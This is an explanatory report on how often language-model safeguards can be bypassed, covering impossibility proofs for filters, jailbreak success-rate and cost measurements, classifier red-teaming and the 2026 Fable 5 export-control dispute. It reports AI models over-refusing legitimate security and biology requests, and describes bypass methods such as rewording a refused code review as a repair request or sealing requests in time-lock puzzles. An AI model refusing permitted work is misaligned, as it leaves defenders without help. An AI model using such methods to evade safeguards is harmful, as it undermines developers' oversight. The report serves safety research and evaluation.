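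Even a short prompt may be hard for an attacker to find. The proof draws its sentences from P₋, which nobody can extract from a real chatbot. Wolf and colleagues used a substitute, a copy of Llama 2 that they had trained to behave badly, and its sentences made the ordinary version misbehave within a few steps. But the behaviours they tested were disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, and the theorem concerns only the next sentence, so neither result shows that an attacker could get pages of accurate instructions out of a model. The theorem also covers the model alone, without the classifiers and account monitoring around it, and it doesn't apply to a behaviour that a developer has removed completely.

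Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, looked for the weakness in the structure of the network. They studied small changes to the numbers that represent a harmful request, especially changes that move the model towards answering while preserving the harmful meaning in its representation. A developer who wanted to cancel every such change would have to adjust the same components that produce helpful answers. Under the paper's assumptions, this creates a trade-off between safety and usefulness. But users can only influence the numbers by typing, and not every change can be produced that way. The result makes it more plausible that weaknesses will persist, but it doesn't show how hard they are to find.

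### The limits of filters

Developers don't rely on the model alone, so other researchers have asked whether a filter could catch whatever the model lets through. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved limits for filters that are separate from the model and cannot see how it works. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic technique for sealing a message quickly so that opening it takes a set amount of computation, with no shortcut. A model with enough computing time can open a harmful request sealed in a puzzle and follow it. A much faster filter can't open the puzzle in time, so it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

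According to the theorem, if time-lock puzzles exist, then for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts there is a matching source of harmful ones. Some language model answers the harmful prompts, but no filter significantly faster than that model can distinguish the two sources. The speed condition is realistic because a filter that checks every message has to use little compute.

The theorem proves only that "there is a language model" with this weakness. Ball and colleagues built that model for the proof and accept that its behaviour may be contrived, but they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have become real ones before. They cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum network, which exploited a flaw that had seemed merely theoretical. That is a reason to take the result seriously, but it doesn't establish that ChatGPT or Claude has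 the same weakness. An attack on the constructed model would take little computation, since sealing a puzzle is quick, but the theorem gives no such estimate for commercial chatbots.

A second theorem in the paper covers filters on answers, including filters that run for longer than the model. It matters only where harm is hard to recognise, as in Ball and colleagues' example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers. They agree that a filter on answers is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. They conclude that external filters can't guarantee safety, which fits Wei and colleagues' view that safeguards must match the model. The theorems don't cover Anthropic's probe, because it reads Claude's activations.

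*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) examines safeguards that rewrite dangerous prompts into safe ones before the model reads them. It proves that such a safeguard cannot simultaneously respond smoothly to small changes in a prompt, leave every safe prompt unchanged and make every result safe. If prompts just inside the safe region pass unchanged, smoothness forces at least one prompt exactly on the boundary to pass unchanged too. Letting a borderline prompt through is not a serious failure, however, and the paper needs further conditions to show that clearly unsafe prompts also get through. The proof also does not cover classifiers that block requests, the kind of safeguard that the large developers use most.

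*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves a more general result about any filter on a model's output. A rule is decidable if some procedure always finishes with a correct verdict on whether a text breaks it. If a model can produce every possible text, a filter that makes no mistakes exists exactly when the rule is decidable, and every filter for an undecidable rule makes infinitely many mistakes. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would do damage when run is not, because no procedure can predict what every program will do.

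A filter can make infinitely many mistakes and still make them rarely. Amer and colleagues show that, for any given pattern of use, some filter blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks harmless answers as rarely as one likes. If answers have a maximum length, there are only finitely many, so a perfect filter exists in principle, even if nobody knows how to build it. Their proof rules out a general guarantee of perfection but, as they say, doesn't establish how often a safeguard fails or how much effort an attack takes.

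They offer a more practical formula, in which the expected damage from each use is at least the probability that the user is an attacker, multiplied by the probability that the attack succeeds and by the harm it would then do. Developers can try to reduce all three numbers, and the impossibility proof does not set a minimum for any of them.

### When the harmful request is also a reasonable one

All these arguments depend on the assumption that a request or an answer is either forbidden or permitted. In cybersecurity, the same answer can help an attacker break into a system and help its owner repair it. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that refusing by topic is therefore inadequate, and proposes judging requests by how much they would help attackers and defenders. Even a perfect judge of the text would sometimes have too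 little information to decide, such as when a user makes an unverified claim to be a nurse.

Current models make this worse by reacting to vocabulary. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber defence competition. All the requests had a legitimate purpose, but the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained words associated with attacks, compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without such words. A defender who uses these words may therefore be refused help that an attacker could get by avoiding them.

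The June 2026 dispute over Fable 5, which concerned a request to fix faulty code, also involved dual use. Willison quotes the security expert Katie Moussouris, who argued that nobody could remove the disputed capability "without making the model worse at fixing bugs and verifying patches". If she is right, recognizing jailbreaks better would not have helped, because the useful answer and the dangerous one were largely the same.

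Of all the arguments for a permanent limit, this one comes closest to showing that safeguards are easy to get round, because the user needs only a plausible request. But it applies only where good and bad uses overlap. It applies strongly to finding bugs and hardly at all to a request for help in planning a murder. Even where uses overlap, a developer can look beyond the text of the request. CNAS lists restricting access to people with a verified identity among the possible responses to a serious jailbreak, which would give the developer some of the information that the request lacks.

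Users can also get around safeguards by splitting a request into parts that each look innocent. *LLM Censorship* (2023) concludes from this that developers should treat controlling outputs as a computer security problem and manage the risks, rather than expect better classifiers to solve it.

### Raising the cost

Computer security works largely by making attacks require a lot of resources, and developers now defend their safeguards in the same terms. When the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to Fable 5, the company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it had aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very resource-intensive to produce, and to detect and stop the successful ones quickly.

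Layering safeguards makes each attempt less likely to succeed. Suppose a harmful request has to get past three safeguards, each of which misses one attempt in ten. If they fail independently, only one attempt in a thousand gets through. Someone who tries a thousand times still has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer closes the account after twenty attempts, the chance falls to about 2%, at least until the person opens another account. Account monitoring can therefore matter as much as a better classifier, although it can't stop someone who succeeds on the first attempt.

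Real safeguards do not fail independently. A model and a classifier trained on similar examples may well miss the same unusual request. Layering safeguards helps most when they have different weaknesses. For example, forged reasoning might get a model to write an obviously harmful answer, but an output classifier could still block it.

CNAS accepts that every model is vulnerable in principle but argues that developers can harden their defences enough to keep successful attacks to a minimum. It cites a test that ended in January 2026, in which red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on Anthropic's defences without finding a universal jailbreak, though they found narrower ones. It also reports that a new automated method made jailbreaks easier to find within weeks. Jailbreaks may therefore not stay hard to find, and Anthropic expects someone to eventually find universal ones for its models.

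The effort needed to bypass a safeguard deters some people more than others. A week's work would put off most of the hobbyists who try things for an evening, but not a well-funded group of hackers. And a jailbreak that took months to discover is easy to copy once its discoverer posts it online. The argument for layered defences is convincing for the ordinary user who rewords a request, but weaker for a capable attacker with time, many accounts and a specific aim. Protection against that attacker depends largely on how quickly the developer notices and closes the gap.

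Safeguards also burden harmless users. If each of three safeguards wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, and they block different ones, together they block nearly 3%. Monitoring has drawbacks too. Anthropic began requiring Fable customers to let it keep their data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and acknowledged that the change carried "real costs" for its relations with them.

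## How often do attempts succeed against current chatbots?

Most single attempts against the best-defended chatbots fail. People who keep trying succeed more often, experts with good tools still bypass the safeguards, and some large developers' chatbots are much easier to bypass than others. Testers measure this by the share of attempts that succeed, the money it takes to find a reliable jailbreak, and the hours experts need to find a universal one.

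The attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed, doesn't account for how much work went into each attempt or how many more the person could make. The price of a successful attack accounts for repeated attempts, but it usually covers only the fees for using the model, not the attacker's skill or the work of building tools. Hours of expert work reflect skill, but they depend on who the experts are and what they already knew. None of these measures shows how much harm a successful answer could do.

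### Success rates per attempt

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has some of the latest figures. The company runs public red-teaming competitions and uses attacks from them to test new models. Attempts to get help with chemical weapons from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, succeeded 1.4% of the time, and attempts involving biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released the same week, the rates were 5.7% and 6.2%. In a competition that month, success rates ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan counts each message in its competitions as an attempt, so a conversation that succeeds only at the tenth message has a success rate of 10%.

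Conley and Chang (2026), researchers at Cisco, counted a whole exchange as one attack in *Proprietary Problems*, and some of their success rates are far higher. They tested 15 models from five companies with 6,986 attacks in which the attacker could react to the model's replies. Rates ranged from 7.9% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.3% for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off. Turning reasoning on cut Grok's rate to 43.5%.

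Each model was also sent 2,006 single prompts. Against GPT-5.4, 2.7% of these succeeded, compared with 24.7% of the longer attacks. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 2.2% and 11.2%. But Amazon's three Nova models did much worse on the single prompts than on the longer attacks, so the longer test can't simply have been a harder version of the shorter one.

Conley and Chang deliberately included difficult prompts, and they tested the models without the filters of a finished product. Their rates therefore don't estimate how often attempts succeed in everyday use. Cisco also sells security products, so it benefits when customers believe that models need extra protection.

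Press coverage made the result sound specific to biological weapons. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, a July 2026 article based on a Wall Street Journal story, put the 88% in its headline. According to the article, Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. But the same range of rates in Cisco's report covers many kinds of request, from requests about murder to attempts to reveal a chatbot's hidden instructions.

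### What fifty attempts add up to

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For Astra's chemical figure of 1.4% and fifty attempts, this gives 1 − 0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 0.51, so about half of the people who tried fifty times would succeed at least once. The chance would be about 14% at GPT-6.1 Terra's rate of 0.3% and about 95% at Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7%.

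Real attempts are not independent, so the calculation can be too high or too low. It overestimates success when some requests are much more likely to get through than others. Suppose one request in ten has a 14% chance per attempt and the other nine have no chance. The average is still 1.4%, but fifty attempts at a randomly chosen request produce a success only about 10% of the time, because repeating the other nine doesn't help. The estimate is also too high if the developer closes the account before the fiftieth attempt.

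The calculation underestimates the chance of success when people learn from refusals. If someone starts with a 1.4% chance per attempt and doubles it to 2.8% after 25 attempts, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts rises to about 65%. A test that uses fixed attacks can't measure this learning.

Gray Swan's competition figures suggest that successes were concentrated among a minority of participants. Across 26 models, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, succeeded at all, and they averaged 133 successes each. If every attempt had had a 2.8% chance of success, anyone who made 25 attempts would have had about even odds of succeeding at least once. But many of the people who never succeeded may have given up after a few messages, so the figures don't separate skill from persistence.

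Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined how successful attempts cluster on particular requests. They sent each harmful request 49 times under each of many settings to two versions of Llama 2, an old model. Under most settings, about 20% of attempts succeeded on average. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries varied much more, and was higher when the successes were spread over more requests.

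Published comparisons sometimes mix the two kinds of rate. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported 89% for its new jailbreak method and 31% for an older one. The new method had 392 chances at each request, while the old one had one. With 392 independent chances, even a method that worked 1% of the time would score 98%. Chouldechova's team also sent unaltered harmful requests to one version of Llama 2, 50 times each, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study, using a different judge, had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model. Much of the success credited to a jailbreak method in such tests may come from repeated attempts.

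### The price of a reliable jailbreak

The price of a successful attack accounts for persistence because it includes the cost of failed attempts. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, launched a leaderboard in July 2026 that ranks models by this price. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same 1,500 attacks against the main models of four developers. They used mostly publicly known techniques, combining them at random in 1,000 of the attacks and having an experienced red-teamer choose the other 500.

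The requests covered five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Each attack was first tried on eight requests in each subject. If it succeeded on at least half, it was tried on 24 more, and attacks that passed that round were tried on the full set of 72. Timm and colleagues used "universal" more narrowly than CNAS, to mean an attack that worked on at least 75% of the full set in one subject.

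The random attacks included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. The attacks the red-teamer chose included 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither set contained any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For those two models, Timm and colleagues are 95% confident that someone using the same random search would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak in any one subject, if one exists.

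FAR.AI's announcement overstated one of these results. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), $58 was enough for an attack on Grok that worked in every subject. In the full report, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one subject, and the random search found no universal jailbreak for Grok in biology.

The announcement also puts the cost of jailbreaking Grok's cyber safeguards at $24, while an appendix to the report puts it at $206. The $24 figure appears to be total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. For the $206 figure, Timm and colleagues modelled an attacker who needs only one jailbreak, and they accounted for near-duplicates. Ten variations on one idea are less likely to produce a jailbreak than ten different ideas, because all ten fail if the idea does. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every set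 of assumptions, so it deserves more trust than the dollar amounts.

The prices assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They also depend on what each developer charges, so a model with higher fees looks more secure, other things being equal. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) avoids that problem by measuring an attacker's effort in computing operations. The computing needed to breach a model varied by up to about fivefold depending on the kind of harm, which an overall success rate would hide.

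FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, because they cost too much to run on this scale, although they can work especially well against strong defences. Its test in the week of 29 June also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model. But in April, CNAS reports, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had found one within six hours. OpenAI may have fixed it before FAR.AI's test. Even so, a model that resists 1,500 ready-made attacks may not resist a skilled team working for a day.

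### Hours of expert work

The British institute has measured how long its own team takes to break several models. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the team had broken every model it had tried. One model took about ten minutes, and another, released six months later, took over seven hours. On a single model, getting past the safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm.

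Davies called this a "pretty rough metric". The ten-minute result came from a public attack the team already knew, so it partly measures how prepared the team was. The six-hour result for GPT-5.5 has a similar problem, because the institute had developed a new automated method two months earlier. Still, the rise from ten minutes to seven hours is large, and Davies attributes such gains mainly to developers' investment in safeguards. In competition data, more capable models were only slightly harder to break.

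Anthropic has documented one such investment in detail. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described a system with one classifier for requests and another for answers. It refused 0.38% of real traffic and added about 23% to computing costs, which made it awkward to use in a product. For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, red-teamers attacked a system of this design and three successors.

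The red-teamers had to find a single approach that got detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic counted an approach as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five questions, and as a universal jailbreak if it worked on all eight. An answer had to contain at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
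|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version, January 2026 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version, which would have refused only 0.05% of real traffic in a month-long trial. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. This is a strong result, but it rests on a small number of vulnerabilities. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The improvement is therefore likely but not certain, even before accounting for the different attackers.

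The count of zero for the two-stage version partly depends on who was testing it. Experts working outside Anthropic's paid programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

After January, testers quickly broke a newer Anthropic model, Fable 5. CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation for the model, reports that the British institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts on a user's behalf. This is consistent with the January result, which concerned a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and only questions about weapons. But 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak on one model is a poor guide to how long the next one will withstand testing.

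### When the judge is wrong

These figures all depend on someone or something deciding which answers count as successes. Usually the judge is another language model, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of answers. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of its errors. If α is the true success rate, the rate the judge reports will on average be

(share of true successes it recognises) × α + (share of failures it mistakes for successes) × (1 − α)

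In one example, attempts succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each model's answers. But because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each model, its scores put the success rate at 60% for the first and 46% for the second. Someone reading only the scores would think the second model was safer.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study whose judge counted empty answers, containing only an end-of-text marker, as successes until the researchers filtered them out. In another study, two judges often misclassified a safe style of response peculiar to Claude 2.1 as compliance. Researchers also define success differently. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), a comparison of six judges, counts partly successful answers as successes when the only options are success and failure.

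*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that a judge's false positives accumulate over repeated attempts by the same formula as real successes. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of refusals as successes, and its errors are independent, fifty attempts against a model that always refuses will produce at least one apparent success about 39% of the time.

Timm and colleagues checked their judge against people's verdicts on 600 answers. It counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and 23.6% of the successes as failures. With those error rates, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% mark, so FAR.AI probably undercounted universal jailbreaks.

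The problem was worst in biology, where the judge missed a third of the successes. If it missed a third for every attack, an attack that always worked would score only about 67%. It can't have missed that many for every attack, because it found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for an earlier model, Grok 4.3. But its misses make the absence of any for Grok 4.5 in biology weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

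An answer can also be detailed, relevant and wrong. FAR.AI's judge looked for specific, usable content but did not check whether it was accurate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Claude Opus 4 got 74.2% of the questions right on a difficult science test. Its score fell to 32.3% with one jailbreak that could evade the older classifiers and to 49% with another. An attacker who got through might receive instructions that didn't work, and a judge like FAR.AI's would still count the attempt as a success. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss of accuracy disappears as models become more capable, so developers can't rely on it as protection.

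Some tests include harmless requests among those they count as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one widely used test classified a request for tips on using adult dating apps as forbidden adult content. Models answered between 31% and 52% of that test's supposedly harmful requests without any jailbreak. A high success rate on requests like these may only mean that a chatbot is sensibly answering harmless questions.

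### Why a success rate needs an over-refusal rate

A chatbot that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, but it would be useless. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index on 1 December that accounts for this by combining the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests of the same type that it answers. Refusals of harmful requests count for more in the score because the index focuses on harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons of mass destruction.

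Artificial Analysis's index draws on four public tests and one of its own, which checks whether models still refuse under common jailbreak techniques. The company tests commercial models through their developers' services, but it runs open models, which anyone can download, without classifiers. Someone seeking harmful help from an open model could also leave out the classifiers, so the comparison is realistic for that kind of misuse. It doesn't show how an open model would behave in a product that used classifiers.

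A single score can hide whether a model tends to answer dangerous requests or refuse harmless ones. For SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, specialists wrote 398 biology requests that a chatbot should refuse when they come from the general public and 144 that it should answer. Across 52 models, refusal rates for the dangerous requests ranged from under 10% to almost 100%. Most models answered nearly all of the harmless requests, and even the most restrictive answered 75%. The most cautious models refused more of the harmless requests, mainly those close to dangerous subjects.

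The test doesn't include jailbreaks, so it doesn't measure how well these refusals withstand attempts to bypass them. It does show that developers can sometimes get a chatbot to refuse more dangerous requests without refusing more harmless ones. SecureBio found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous requests rose by almost 30% over three months, with no change in how often it answered harmless ones. In the same period, GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 began refusing fewer dangerous requests. Developers can change a chatbot's safeguards without changing its name, so even a carefully measured success rate may be out of date within weeks.

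## When does a bypass count as a serious failure?

A success rate counts every bypass equally, though one bypass might produce a working cyberattack and another a bug report that any programmer could have got elsewhere. In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous it was that Amazon's researchers had bypassed Claude Fable 5's safeguards. The government's response led Anthropic to shut the model down for everyone. Developers and policy researchers then proposed scales for rating the severity of a jailbreak.

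### The dispute over Fable 5

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and repairing weaknesses in important software. Fable 5 was available to everyone. Anthropic had repeatedly said that models of this class were too good at hacking for general release (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*), so Fable's safeguards mattered a great deal. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on them in the month before the launch.

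Amazon's researchers soon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a White House call about something else, and officials referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's best models. By the next morning at least five other companies had also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

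A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down because of a national security threat they did not describe. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it needs an export licence. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national access, even its own foreign employees in the United States. The letter gave no reason for the restrictions and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about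 10 p.m. it had shut both versions down for everyone.

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer can currently offer. Anthropic made changes, but an official told Axios that the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing body, found the first changes inadequate (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026).

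On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the two models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### Three readings of one report

Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, and most of what the public knows about it comes from her and Anthropic. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it gave usable answers when the researchers asked it to fix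 the code instead. They then manually turned those answers into scripts for testing the repairs.

Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Its first account, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, described the model finding and fixing flaws but did not mention an exploit. The exploit and Moussouris's test scripts may be much the same thing, since one way to test a fix is to try the attack it should stop.

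Officials thought the bypass was dangerous because of what the model could do without its safeguards. One told Axios that the government did not see other models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the administration reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable, foreign adversaries could too. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. But Nolan (2026) notes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the evidence for this was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

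In July the head of the department's export-control bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call, as S&P Global (2026) reported. He said CAISI makes such assessments. Without CAISI's findings, outsiders can't check whether the bypass exposed anything unusual. The order came a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent, so officials had little time to test the bypass if they first heard of it from Jassy.

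Anthropic thought the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. It tried the same tasks on weaker models and found that several, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Dozens of security experts made a similar argument in an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. But Moussouris, who signed it, says her colleagues had not read the report, so the letter reflects their experience of other models more than knowledge of this bypass.

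Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the bypass gave little help with the code in the report, but they don't show what it would have done with harder code. The researchers had chosen or planted the flaws, and weaker models could find them. That would be true even if the bypass could also get Fable to find flaws that no other model can. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it describes no test on flaws of that kind. Such a test would have been the best way to decide between Anthropic's interpretation and the government's.

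Moussouris denies that there was a bypass. Defenders constantly ask for help finding a flaw, fixing it and checking the repair, and Moussouris called Fable's response "the model working as intended". On this reading, Fable's only mistake was to refuse the first request. The request was reasonable, but an attacker looking for flaws can also ask for a repair and will learn much the same from the answer, so the first refusal failed if Anthropic meant it to keep that information back.

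Officials may also have known of other bypasses. CNAS writes that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had reportedly jailbroken the model, but Anthropic understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak. The public argument about weaker models covers only Amazon's jailbreak.

### What each side stood to gain

Amazon had little obvious reason to exaggerate, because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and a shutdown threatened that investment. It is unclear whether Jassy expected a shutdown, or whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model.

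Anthropic had strong reasons to call the bypass minor. Investors had just valued it at $965 billion, and it had filed to go public. Once the model was offline, Anthropic also had a reason to settle. Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that a continuing quarrel could have delayed the share sale. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to future models, staff to help test them and computing power for government research. The fact that the controls ended therefore doesn't show how far the repair itself had satisfied the government.

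The administration had already quarrelled with Anthropic earlier in the year, when the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes without restriction and the government labelled it a "supply chain risk". Officials also distrusted Anthropic's handling of Mythos. They had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use it, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. If so, Amazon's report strengthened a case that some officials were already making.

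David Sacks, a White House adviser, denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute and said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had not refused to resolve the issue (*They screwed us*, 2026), and Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, questioned whether objective security concerns motivated the order. The order also gave officials leverage over the whole industry. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the government's voluntary process for new models.

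Moussouris was not working for Anthropic, according to an extract from The Atlantic in Willison's *15 posts tagged "jailbreaking"*. But Luta Security's business is managing vulnerability reports, and Moussouris had spent years negotiating exemptions from international export controls for defensive work. This background provided relevant expertise, but it also made Moussouris likely to oppose the order.

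### The safety margin

Anthropic's claim that the bypass was minor depends on how it sets its classifiers. The classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities. They also block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, which Anthropic made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A margin helps against jailbreaks by making harmful requests harder to disguise. Suppose a classifier scores requests for danger from 0 to 100, and the truly harmful ones score 70 or more. If the developer blocks only those, a disguise that lowers a harmful request's score from 70 to 69 gets it through. If the developer blocks everything from 40 upwards, the disguise has to lower that score by more than 30 points. A disguise that lowers scores by 20 points would let through a probably harmless request that scored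 50, but a harmful one that scored 75 would drop only to 55 and stay blocked. With real classifiers, a disguise may work much better on some requests than on others.

Anthropic calls a bypass minor if it reaches only the margin or, in some cases, the ambiguous requests beyond it. More serious bypasses unlock a specific harmful behaviour, and the worst are universal. On 30 June the company classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by then as minor. It also said that nobody had found a universal one, although the British AI Security Institute had quickly jailbroken Fable in testing.

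If a chatbot refuses some harmless requests to leave a wide safety margin, getting it to answer after a refusal is weak evidence of danger. A tester who does so has found a bypass, but still has to examine what the answer would let someone do. Developers could also use the margin as an excuse, deciding after a bypass that whatever the chatbot released was harmless anyway.

Anthropic made that harder in July by publishing a list of what the classifiers should block. It sorts cybersecurity tasks into four groups:

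- **Prohibited:** tasks that help attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware. Fable should refuse all of these.
- **High-risk dual use:** tasks that security professionals do but that could cause serious harm, including developing exploits and finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss. Fable should refuse these too, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trustworthy users.
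- **Low-risk dual use:** tasks that more often serve defence, including finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find. Fable allows many of these and blocks a large share as part of the margin.
- **Benign:** ordinary work such as debugging and fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities. The classifiers are not supposed to block it, though they sometimes do.

By this list, most of what Amazon's researchers obtained was low-risk or benign. The exploit demonstration is harder to classify that way, because Anthropic says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. This weakens Anthropic's description of the episode as "routine defensive cybersecurity work", even though other models could write the same demonstration.

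The list also shows how hard the classifier's task is. Finding a vulnerability is high-risk or low-risk depending on whether other models could find it too. A request to fix a file may look the same whether the file contains a beginner's mistake or a flaw that only a few experts would notice. Blocking all such requests stops the dangerous ones but also prevents a lot of ordinary programming.

### What the repair cost

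Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles variations. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers consider both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. That is compatible with the official's account that CAISI rejected the first fixes, since safeguards can be strong overall and still fail against one technique. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Fable's safeguards held in FAR.AI's July tests, but those tests almost certainly involved the repaired version.

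The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and the older Opus 4.8 answers those requests instead. Anthropic admitted the increase when it announced the repair but gave no figure, so readers can only roughly compare the benefit with the drawback. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that debugging is the daily work of defence. Large companies may get access to Mythos, but most organisations never will, and those that most need help will get it from a weaker model.

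According to Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and write the exploit demonstration. Sending the request to Opus therefore keeps very little from an attacker for flaws of that difficulty. The repair matters for harder flaws that Fable can find and Opus can't, but there it also hinders defenders. Anthropic's claim that the bypass was harmless thus makes the repair harder to justify on security grounds, though it may have been necessary to get the model back online.

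### Scales for rating a jailbreak

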